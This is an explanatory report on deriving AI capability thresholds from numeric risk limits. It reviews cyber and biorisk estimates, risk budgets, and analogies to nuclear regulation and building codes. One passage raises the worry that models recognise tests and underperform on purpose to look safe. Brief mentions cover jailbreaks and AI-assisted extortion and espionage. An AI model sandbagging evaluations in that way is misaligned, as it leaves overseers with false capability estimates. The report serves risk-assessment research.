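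One capability score may not be enough. A model might be good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them, and Anterola and colleagues track these two abilities separately because they advance at different rates. With two scores, there is no single highest tolerable c. A developer might tolerate a high score on either test but not on both, so it would need a rule for which combinations are acceptable. Separate thresholds are simpler, but to set each one, the developer has to assume something about the other score.

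The test conditions are also part of the threshold. On the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use, models do better when they can generate more text, and they were still improving at 100 million tokens (small pieces of text). A model that fails every attempt within that token budget may succeed with a larger one. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the budget and the number of trials in advance.

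Small numbers of trials leave much uncertainty. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues require safeguards only when the lower end of such a range is above zero, so that one lucky result doesn't trigger them. But with their statistical method, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so a single success can still trigger safeguards. The upper end matters more for deriving a threshold from a risk limit, because the developer needs to know how capable the model might be. Campos and colleagues also want evaluations to produce upper estimates of capability, with testers trying as hard as real attackers would.

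Even a careful test can mislead. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that models may recognise when someone is testing them and that developers may train models to do well on particular benchmarks. A dangerous model that recognised a test could look safe by performing below its ability. If a model had been trained to do well on the benchmark, its high score could overstate the risk, because the model might be less useful to attackers than the experts had imagined.

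### A worked example

All the estimates in this example are invented. A model may add at most 1 percentage point to the annual chance of a cyberattack costing over $500 million, a limit that uses the figures from the fictional rule by Campos and colleagues. The developer's analysts expect 20 attempts a year at an attack of this size. They estimate that a model scoring 40% on a hacking test would add 0.02 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. For scores of 50%, 60% and 70%, the additions are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 points.

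If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p for small chances. A model scoring 50% therefore adds about 20 × 0.05 = 1 percentage point a year, just within the limit. The table gives the added annual chance for each score, assuming that almost no attempts would succeed without AI. The safeguards in the fourth column remove 60% of the model's help.

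| Test score | Added chance per attempt (percentage points) | Added annual chance: 20 attempts, no safeguards | 20 attempts, with safeguards | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 2 attempts, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.40% | 0.16% | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 1.00% | 0.40% | 9.5% | 0.10% |
| 60% | 0.12 | 2.4% | 0.96% | 21% | 0.24% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 5.8% | 2.4% | 45% | 0.60% |

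With 20 attempts and no safeguards, the capability threshold is 50%. The safeguards raise it to 60% because they remove 60% of the added chance, slightly more than the 58% required. A model scoring 70% would need safeguards that remove about 83% of the added chance. Without safeguards that strong, the developer could not release the model and stay within the limit.

The threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. If there are 200 a year, even a model scoring 40% adds 3.9 percentage points, so the threshold falls below every score in the table. The same safeguards would reduce this to 1.6 points, which is still too much. If there are only 2 attempts a year, a model scoring 70% adds 0.6 points, and the threshold is above every score in the table. The developer would then have to extend its estimates to higher scores, and would need a harder test if the threshold is above 100%.

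A tenfold error in the number of attempts matters about as much as a tenfold change in the limit. A company that wanted a particular capability threshold could get it by adjusting the estimated number of attempts instead of the limit, and an outsider who saw only the limit and the threshold would not notice.

Smaller errors may leave the threshold unchanged or shift it a lot. Among the scores in the table, the threshold is 50% for any number of attempts from 9 to 20, but a 21st attempt lowers it to 40%. Doubling the limit to 2% would leave the threshold at 50%, while halving it would lower the threshold to 40%. Because a score of 50% puts the risk right at the limit, even a small safety buffer of the kind Caputo and colleagues recommend would lower the threshold to 40%.

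The example also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. Suppose each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success without AI, so that 20 attempts a year give an annual chance of about 1%. A model scoring 40% raises the chance per attempt to 0.07%. If it also makes attacks easy enough that the number of attempts rises to 30, the annual chance becomes about 2.1%. The model has then added 1.1 percentage points, and the threshold is now below 40%. Anterola and colleagues include both effects in their calculation. Murray and colleagues also estimate both. They expect more people to attempt an attack when it is more likely to work, but they don't model this link.

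### Risk budgets

The 1% limit in the example covers one kind of attack, but a company or a society may want to limit the total risk from many kinds. It can then set a risk budget, which is a total divided among the sources of risk. If the shares add up to no more than the total, the chance that at least one of the harms occurs also stays within the total.

US rocket launch rules show how shares of risk relate to a total. According to Koessler and colleagues, the rules used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, which add up to 90 in a million. A single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, later replaced them. The overall strictness barely changed, but a launch could now offset more danger from debris with less from toxic gas.

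An AI developer first divides the risk limit among scenarios. Murray and colleagues say that a developer should work out how the scenario it has modelled relates to the wider category of risk, then translate the general limit into one for that scenario. Suppose the attacks in the example account for only a quarter of the serious cyber risk that a model adds. If the 1% limit covers all of that risk, the limit for these attacks is 0.25%. The capability threshold then falls below 40% without safeguards, and from 60% to 40% with them. A developer that compared the risk from one scenario with the whole limit would set its threshold much too high.

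Developers can also divide a risk budget among capabilities, as SaferAI proposes. Campos and colleagues would let each capability's expected benefits and the company's strategic priorities influence the shares. This is reasonable if the total stays fixed. But a company that exceeds its cyber limit could raise it by moving budget from biology, so the limit would no longer restrain the company much. To prevent this, the company would have to fix the shares before it knew the test results, or at least explain any later transfer.

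Dividing the risk budget among models is harder, because a fixed limit per model allows more total risk as more models share the same attackers. Suppose the limit is 1 percentage point per model, and the 20 attempts are spread evenly across ten models that all score 70% and have no safeguards. Each model helps with two attempts and adds 0.6 points, which is within the limit, but together they add about 5.8 points. If the same attackers had all used one model, that model would have exceeded the limit nearly sixfold. A company could therefore meet a per-model limit by splitting one product into several.

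Applying the limit to all of a developer's models combined would stop a company from doing this, but it would not cap the total risk from all developers. In the example, the ten models could come from ten companies. Measuring marginal risk against a world that includes competitors' models makes the problem worse. If one of the ten companies withdrew its model, the attackers could switch to another, so each company could truthfully say that its own model added no risk. Yet the annual chance would fall by 5.8 percentage points if all ten withdrew their models.

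Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. Caputo and colleagues note that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, even though society accepts the combined risk from all of them. Ziosi and colleagues list how risk builds up across the industry as an open problem. Capping the total risk would require a common baseline and someone to divide the allowed risk among developers. Developers' shares would also have to shrink when new companies entered the market, unless the overall risk had fallen for other reasons.

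### When the world changes but the model does not

Jackson and colleagues write in their paper on Bayesian networks that the same capability may be manageable in one context and intolerable in another. When conditions change, the developer should update the estimates in the risk model, keep the risk limit the same, and recalculate the capability threshold.

More attackers should lower the capability threshold. In the example, if a new criminal group raised the number of attempts from 20 to 40, the threshold without safeguards would fall from 50% to 40%. A previously acceptable model that scored 50% would then need safeguards. The developer may not need to test the model again. Caputo and colleagues point out that it can combine the old test results with the new information about threats.

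Better defences should raise the threshold if they stop enough of the relevant attacks. If companies repaired software flaws faster, and this halved the help that attackers got from a model at every score, a model scoring 60% would add about 1.2 percentage points a year. That is still over the limit, so among the scores in the table the threshold would stay at 50%. Anterola and colleagues did a similar calculation for defenders who use AI themselves. If these defences prevented half the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall from about $68 billion to $43 billion a year. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain, mainly from more skilled attackers, so the harm from public access would still far exceed the $1 billion limit.

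Safeguards can also become less effective. If attackers found a trick that reduced the safeguards' effect from 60% to 30%, a model scoring 60% would add about 1.7 points and the threshold with those safeguards would return to 50%. The developer could repair the safeguards and restrict access in the meantime. It could do neither if it had published the weights, which is a reason to allow for future attacks when setting a threshold for open models.

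If other companies' models make attacks easier and a developer adds those models to its baseline, its own model will appear to add less risk. The capability threshold would then rise even though the world had become more dangerous. To avoid this, the developer has to keep the original baseline or deliberately choose a new one and explain the effect.

If analysts discovered that there had always been 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the threshold should fall just as it would if attempts had actually doubled. Attack attempts and partial successes are useful evidence because they are more common than disasters. By the example's estimates, a model scoring 60% without safeguards adds 2.4 percentage points to the annual chance of a huge attack. Even if that estimate were correct, a year without a huge attack would be very likely, so observing one would hardly test the estimate. Finding 40 attempts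 instead of 20 would be much more informative, and the developer could act on it before a huge attack succeeded.

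## How reliable are the risk estimates that join the two tiers?

In the invented cyber example, each step up the test scale multiplied the risk by about 2.5, so an estimate wrong by that factor would put the capability threshold one step too high or too low. Since 2025, researchers have published several estimates linking AI capabilities to probabilities of harm, and most are uncertain by much more than a factor of 2.5. They rest largely on the judgement of experts and forecasters, because few of the stages between a test score and a disaster have been measured.

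### Estimates of cyber risk

SaferAI began with a pilot study of a single step in an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. They told the experts that the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then estimated the group's chance of success with each of five imagined AI models, defined by the hardest Cybench task each could solve.

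The experts had 15 minutes per task to read about the task, make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Seven experts finished the workshop, and the researchers removed answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The results suggested that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

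Much of that last range comes from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solved hard problems would help them a lot. The other thought that success at hacking exercises would make little difference, because the exercises are tidy, isolated problems and real attacks are messier.

Suppose a developer would accept a chance of up to 40% at this step. The fastest human team took about two hours on the third task and about four on the fourth. The first group's final estimates averaged 39% for the third task and 58% for the fourth, so the capability threshold would fall between them. The second group's estimates were 30% and 33%, so a model could solve both tasks and stay well within the limit. The pilot's results therefore don't show which of two neighbouring thresholds is right.

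The discussions may have widened the gap. Before discussing the four-hour task, one expert in the first group put the chance at 40%, close to the 35% given by an expert in the second. Afterwards, the first expert moved to 55% and the second to 33%. With so few people, it is hard to know whether they were persuaded by good arguments or influenced by the views of others in their group.

SaferAI's later and larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers whole attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the study's nine risk models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level for each. They did this twice, with a discussion in between.

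For the other eight risk models, a language model played five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. In the resulting models, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, which were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable attackers.

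Part of that fall seems to be an artefact. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the human-made baseline, which removed some of the extreme outcomes that had raised the baseline average. They also sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks too. A developer could not sensibly set a capability threshold using a risk curve that dips as capability rises.

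For the ransomware model, the researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high with the human estimates. A difference that large would move the threshold by more than two steps on the scale of the invented example.

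The human experts also disagreed about quantities, and more so for harder tasks. Estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which thresholds are meant to identify. The best models have since come close to a perfect score on Cybench, so developers now need estimates for the levels on which the experts disagreed most. All four parts of the calculation (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on just one would not reduce it much.

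The capability threshold also depends on whether a developer compares the average or the median estimate with its risk limit. In the human experts' results, a few extremely high simulated outcomes raised the average increase in risk above at least three quarters of all outcomes. Using the average would therefore give a much stricter threshold than using the median.

The study leaves out safeguards because determined attackers can currently get around most of them. This has little effect on the estimate of the first capability threshold, which assumes no safeguards, but the results cannot show which safeguards would be strong enough above that threshold. The study also leaves out new defences, so its estimates may be too high. It advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and describes the estimates as more useful for comparing risks and locating disagreements.

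### Bayesian networks

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed Bayesian networks that would combine expert estimates with other evidence. Each node is a variable with several possible states and a probability for each. In their phishing example, one node has four possible states for how much AI increases the number of phishing attacks. Other nodes influence it, such as the availability of AI tools for attackers and the quality of phishing detection.

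The risk estimates would draw on model tests, crime records, reports on attackers' methods and expert opinion. Where data is scarce, an expert's estimate can count as a small dataset, with more confident experts given larger ones. Real data would gradually outweigh it. This works well if more confident experts know more, but SaferAI's ransomware panel gives some reason to doubt that they do. The researchers measured whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were about as confident when their estimates were far from the average as when they were close to it.

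Jackson and colleagues collect evidence that could inform a phishing network, and its quality varies. A 2024 experiment made a direct comparison, in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system and 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. Jackson and colleagues also cite a rise in recorded phishing attacks from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Chatbots spread during this period, but we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the rise was due to AI.

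The case study shows how to break a vague threshold into measurable variables. Jackson and colleagues leave validating such networks to future research because no objective dataset exists for intolerable AI risks. They suggest several tests, including whether experts find the structure plausible and whether its results agree with other measures of risk. A more demanding test would give the network only the data available before a known incident and check whether it predicted what happened. For this test, they suggest two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored spying operation.

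Until researchers run such tests, nobody knows whether a network's estimates would be precise enough to choose between two capability levels. The same applies to another 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues, which adapts the probabilistic risk assessment used in older industries to AI. Jackson and colleagues describe its core as qualitative and semi-quantitative. The proposal breaks paths to harm into smaller steps, and Bayesian networks could then supply a probability for each step.

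### Estimates of biological risk

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

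Experts in the survey also estimated the risk with safeguards in place, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get past safeguards), and if major economies required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer should not credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction, because the screening depends on governments and other companies.

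Half of non-experts succeeding in making a virus seems more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet the experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower for it. The difference may be noise, but even so, a developer could hardly use these figures to decide which of the two capabilities should trigger safeguards first.

Individual forecasts vary far more than the medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 forecasters and experts about a similar outbreak in 2028, defined as killing at least 100,000 people or doing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. The middle half of the answers therefore spans a 200-fold range, or almost six steps in the invented example.

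Suppose everyone agreed that a capability would multiply the risk by five. Someone who assumes a baseline risk of 0.005% a year would expect the capability to add 0.02 percentage points a year, while someone who assumes 1% would expect it to add 4. If the limit were an increase of 1 point, the first person would see no need for a threshold at this capability, and the second would want the threshold set at a much lower level of capability.

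Another estimate, in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), starts from a capability threshold and works towards the risk of epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups. AI crosses the threshold if it enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a known virus, as measured in a randomised trial, and also helps produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, crossing this threshold would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

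Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%). These figures are similar to Righetti's, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than a separate study would give.

The ratio between the before and after estimates is more certain than either estimate, because both depend on some of the same uncertain quantities, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic. If that number is higher than expected, both estimates rise together. The overlap between their ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. Righetti's central estimates imply about a sevenfold increase in risk, the reviewers' estimates imply about a sixfold increase, and the experts surveyed by Williams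 and colleagues predicted a fivefold increase for a different capability. These results are not independent, since Righetti also worked on that survey and drew on forecasting data for his model. Still, they suggest that people can agree better on how much a capability multiplies the risk than on how large the risk is.

A limit stated as a multiple of the baseline would suit this evidence best, but Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the absolute increase. Righetti's central estimate is an absolute increase of about 0.85 percentage points, which is just within a limit of 1 point, but the upper end of his range is far above it.

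### Checking forecasts against results

A randomised trial has now directly tested one step in these calculations. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks attempting harmless laboratory tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models, including some without their biological safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups in how many participants completed the core tasks.

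Parry and colleagues asked their 77 participants to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Expertise in virology did not make people better at judging how much AI would help a beginner. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%.

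The trial doesn't settle how much AI helps. If the groups were about equal in size, the headline percentages represent roughly four people against five. On four of the five individual tasks, more participants succeeded in the AI group, and they seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. From the pooled data, Hong estimates that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. A trial of this size could rule out a huge effect but is too small to place a model precisely on a scale of capability.

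After learning the results, 65 of the original participants forecast the risk of an outbreak again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also became much narrower. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial and to seeing other people's forecasts, so some of the new agreement may be conformity.

The median changed little because participants connected laboratory success only loosely to the overall risk. When they considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, about twice as high as before. If a fivefold rise in novices' success only doubles the risk, a twofold error in the risk estimate could move a capability threshold to a success rate five times as high. Even fairly good risk estimates would then give only a rough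 idea of where the threshold belongs.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists on the laboratory test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In cyber risk modelling from 2022, AI matched human experts at phishing, with a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its progress. Two years later, the automated system in the phishing experiment matched the human experts tested, with a click rate of 54%. Because people have overestimated AI as a laboratory assistant but underestimated it on tests and at writing phishing messages, a developer cannot correct for these errors by always adjusting its estimates in the same direction.

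Other steps are harder to check, as the table shows.

| Step in the risk model | What could test it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A novice completes the technical work with AI | Trials with and without AI | Few people complete the whole task, so results are imprecise |
| A victim falls for an AI-written message | Controlled experiments | A click is only the start of an attack |
| Criminals attempt a cyberattack | Crime records and reports on attackers | Failed and undetected attacks are often missing |
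| A cyberattack causes a given amount of damage | Reports from victims | Costs fluctuate from year to year, and extreme losses are rare |
| Someone attempts a biological attack | Police and intelligence records | Public data may omit foiled and abandoned plots |
| An engineered virus causes a large epidemic | Natural epidemics, as an indirect guide | No deliberate epidemic has happened |

Some estimates already use incident data. SaferAI used threat reports and past cases to set the baselines for its cyber models, so checking the models against those same cases would prove little. A fair test would use incidents that occurred after the researchers fixed their estimates, and would have to include failed attacks. Governments may be able to run better tests than developers because they have access to private records, as Righetti points out for biological attacks.

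### Can anyone quantify these risks?

Much of the criticism of these estimates comes from the researchers who make them. SaferAI's cyber study lists several gaps in the data. Attackers mostly reveal their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Estimating the chance of success requires knowing how many attempts failed, but failed attempts tend to go unrecorded. Data more than a year old may also be misleading.

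Attackers also change their methods. One ransomware gang used to both encrypt and steal victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. Defenders and police adapt in turn, so an estimate can soon be out of date.

Unknown paths to harm are a deeper problem. SaferAI's method estimates how much AI increases an existing risk, so it fails when the risk does not yet exist. For example, if no amateur hackers currently attack uranium processing plants, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The researchers would have to invent an absolute number instead, and for an attack nobody has thought of, they would not know which number to invent. Murray and colleagues also note in their pilot that scenarios in which people lose control of AI are unprecedented by definition. None of the estimates above covers that risk.

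According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts noted that biological data is uncertain, that conditions vary from place to place, and that laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, or practical skill that is hard to write down. These problems make it harder to measure how much AI helps in biology.

The usual reply is that capability thresholds rest on the same judgements, unstated. Two biology studies from February 2026 support this reply. In the Active Site trial, AI gave novices little or no measurable help with completing laboratory work. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks when they had AI. A capability threshold based on the computer tasks would call for safeguards on models that would not need them under a threshold based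 on laboratory success. To choose between the two, a developer has to judge whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill mostly holds attackers back, and building a risk model would require the same judgement.

This reply shows that a developer can't avoid judging the risk, but not that expressing the judgement as a number makes it more accurate. Capability thresholds also have a practical advantage, because people can agree on one without agreeing on the probability behind it. In SaferAI's pilot, one group thought that a model able to solve the four-hour task would give criminals a 58% chance of success, and the other thought 33%. Both figures are above the 25% baseline, and members of both groups might have supported safeguards for such a model.

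Numbers are more useful for finding out why people disagree. The pilot's figures showed that the dispute was about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, and Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of the same kind would not resolve it. They recommend trials that measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats expert judgement as a necessary intermediate step because risk cannot be calculated directly from capability.

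For now, the estimates can support coarse decisions. If nearly every plausible figure exceeds the limit, as in the cyber analysis by Anterola and colleagues, a developer has good reason to require safeguards even without knowing the exact risk. When the limit falls in the middle of a range as wide as Righetti's, the estimate supports several capability thresholds equally well, and the choice among them has to be made on other grounds.

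## Do numeric safety targets shape operating rules in other industries?

Older industries have also had to set limits on disasters that happen too rarely for their frequency to be measured. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that most of these industries use risk thresholds directly. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. They described indirect use as less common and gave US nuclear regulation as an example of it.

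Some industries use numeric safety targets indirectly. Building codes and drinking-water guidelines turn a risk number into rules that engineers and water companies can follow without estimating risk themselves. In the nuclear industry, the numbers have shaped some US rules much more than others.

### The US nuclear safety goals

Until 1975, nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk from a US power reactor. Regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, to adopt numeric goals. The NRC began trying out a version in 1983 and issued its final policy in August 1986 (NRC, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, 2025).

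The policy starts with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two health objectives put numbers on this:

- For an average person within 1 mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. This works out at 5 in 10 million per year.
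- For people within 10 miles (50 in the 1983 version), the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, or 2 in a million per year.

The health objectives are impractical for routine decisions about a plant, because deaths depend on the site and the evacuation as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore uses surrogate limits on events inside the plant. The chance of severe damage to the reactor core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year. The chance of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000 per year.

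NRC staff derived the release limit from the health objective. They used existing risk studies to look for the release frequency that would keep the risk of prompt death within that objective. For example, if a large early release killed 5% of the people within a mile, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such a release would give each person there a 5 in 10 million yearly risk of death, which equals the objective.

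The core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 predates the NRC's health objectives. The advisory committee proposed the figure as a goal in 1980. It also wanted a separate limit on large releases after a meltdown, because sabotage, earthquakes and other complications made it hard to show with high confidence that meltdowns would be much rarer than that. The NRC later kept the figure as a convenient stand-in for the health objectives.

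The regulator abandoned a third surrogate. The 1986 policy suggested limiting the chance of a "large release" to 1 in a million per year but didn't define the term. In 1993, after years of work on a definition, the staff concluded that any version of the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop. In this case the health objectives did affect the surrogate, since the regulator stopped trying to apply it after a calculation showed the mismatch.

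### A requirement the goals helped to stop, and one they did not

The goals matter most when the NRC considers a backfit, a new requirement for existing plants. If the requirement goes beyond what the NRC considers adequate protection, the agency must show that it would increase safety substantially and that the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC uses the surrogates to help decide what counts as substantial. Cutting the yearly chance of core damage by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) clearly qualifies, while smaller reductions need further scrutiny.

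The NRC's safety goals do not decide whether a plant gets a licence, because in 1990 the commissioners judged risk estimates too uncertain for that. The *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) describes the 1986 policy as "not a regulation" but says it influenced regulatory actions. GovAI similarly recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

The US response to the 2011 Fukushima accident shows that regulators can order a safety upgrade even when its estimated costs exceed its estimated benefits. Some US reactors hold in radioactive material with the same type of containment structure as the reactors that melted down in Japan. In 2012, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended fitting these reactors with better vents to relieve pressure in an accident, and with filters on the vents to catch radioactive material. The staff estimated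 that the costs would exceed the benefits, but argued that factors they could not quantify justified the expense. In 2013 the commissioners ordered the better vents and asked for more analysis of the filters.

In the NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015), the staff reversed their recommendation of the filters. They found no risk of early death in any accident they analysed, and a cancer risk less than a tenth of the health objective. They concluded that filters would reduce the consequences of an accident but could not count as a substantial improvement. That August, the commissioners voted 3–1 against asking the public about the filters, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who wanted them.

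A health objective ten times stricter would still have been met, so the finding depended less on the exact figure than on which harms the goals cover. Filters would also have reduced land contamination and economic losses, but the goals cover only deaths. NRC staff had pointed out in 1997 that contaminated land can be a major cost of a nuclear accident, as at Chernobyl. In 2013, the commissioners chose not to explore a separate goal for property damage.

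New risk estimates also influenced the decision, so the goals only partly explain it. The 2015 analysis estimated a lower chance of core damage than the 2012 one, and it showed that pumping in water would bring much of the benefit without a filter. Outsiders could at least follow the reasoning, because the staff published their comparison with the objectives. In that comparison, the risk stayed within both limits even in a test that assumed nobody evacuated.

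The case also shows that a risk limit can restrain the regulator instead of the industry. By 1990 the NRC had reviewed a sample of plants and found that they already did better than the health objectives. For such plants, the goals mainly serve as an argument against further requirements. AI proposals rely on a risk limit forcing companies to do more, but a lenient limit could have the opposite effect.

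### From a crack probability to a temperature

A less famous nuclear rule is closer to a capability threshold. Neutrons from the core gradually make a reactor's steel vessel brittle. If cold water then suddenly cools the hot vessel, a small flaw can grow into a crack through the whole wall. Nobody can measure the chance of such a crack directly, but engineers can estimate how brittle the steel has become. They express this as a temperature, which rises with brittleness.

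The 1985 rule set the limit at 270°F for most parts of the vessel. In the analysis behind the rule, that limit corresponded to a yearly chance of about 5 in a million that a crack would go through the vessel wall. An operator that expects its vessel to exceed the limit must reduce the vessel's exposure to neutrons, take other corrective action or carry out its own detailed analysis. Operators compare a temperature with a limit, much as an AI developer compares a test score with a capability threshold.

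The NRC's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) added a second set of temperature limits that plants may choose instead of the original ones. The new limits are based on a crack probability of 1 in a million per year, which is five times stricter than the earlier risk limit. The rule still eased the burden on plants, because better data and models had lowered the estimated risk by more than a factor of five.

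The NRC attached conditions to the looser limits. Operators must inspect their vessels with ultrasound to confirm that flaws are no larger or more numerous than assumed in the analysis. They must also compare the predicted embrittlement with measurements on samples of the vessel's steel. Industry commenters wanted to drop this comparison, but the NRC kept it and added two more statistical tests. The NRC also refused to extend the rule to new reactor designs, since the analysis might not hold for them. An AI developer would face the same problem with every new generation of models, since an analysis of earlier models might not hold for the new ones.

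An outsider can retrace most of this derivation, because the NRC published the technical reports, the limit and its replies to comments. Apostolakis, who chaired the NRC's advisory committee in 2002, called the choice of limit "a value judgment" that should reflect the safety goals and the uncertainties, and he expected a much stricter figure than any the staff had proposed by then. The timing is also somewhat suspicious, because several vessels were approaching the old limit when the NRC relaxed it, but others can use the published evidence to judge whether the relaxation was justified.

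### Building codes

A structural engineer in the United States can design a safe floor without calculating any probability of collapse. Under ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' building standard, the engineer multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6. If each weight is 10 tonnes, the floor must support 28 tonnes. For a steel beam, the engineer also counts only 90% of the calculated bending strength.

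These safety factors come from a target for reliability. Strength and load both vary, so their difference, the safety margin M, has a mean and a standard deviation. The reliability index is

β = mean of M / standard deviation of M

If M follows a normal distribution, a β of 3 means a 0.13% chance of failure. Spread over a 50-year life, this is about 3 in 100,000 per year, the ASCE 7 target for an ordinary building part that would fail gradually and without bringing down much else. Committees choose safety factors that bring β close to the target for a wide range of typical beams and columns.

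Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues (1980), working for the US National Bureau of Standards, derived the original targets from existing building codes. They calculated the reliability of structures that met those codes, found a reliability index (β) of about 3 under ordinary loads, and adopted that as the target for new safety factors. The target was therefore based on the risk society already accepted, and its main effect was to make safety more even across materials and types of load.

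Since then, the target has itself influenced design rules. Hospitals have a stricter target, about 5 in a million per year, and the 2016 edition requires them to withstand a wind expected once in 3,000 years, compared with once in 700 years for ordinary buildings. Committees revise the standard about every six years as they gather data on wind, snow and materials. Other engineers can repeat the calculations from published statistics. The probabilities leave out gross mistakes in design and construction, which cause many collapses, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many buildings will fall down.

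AI developers could copy the first step by calculating the risk that their existing capability thresholds imply. But builders had decades of experience showing that the risk under their old rules was tolerable, while a few years without an AI catastrophe provide much weaker evidence about the next, more capable model.

### Drinking water

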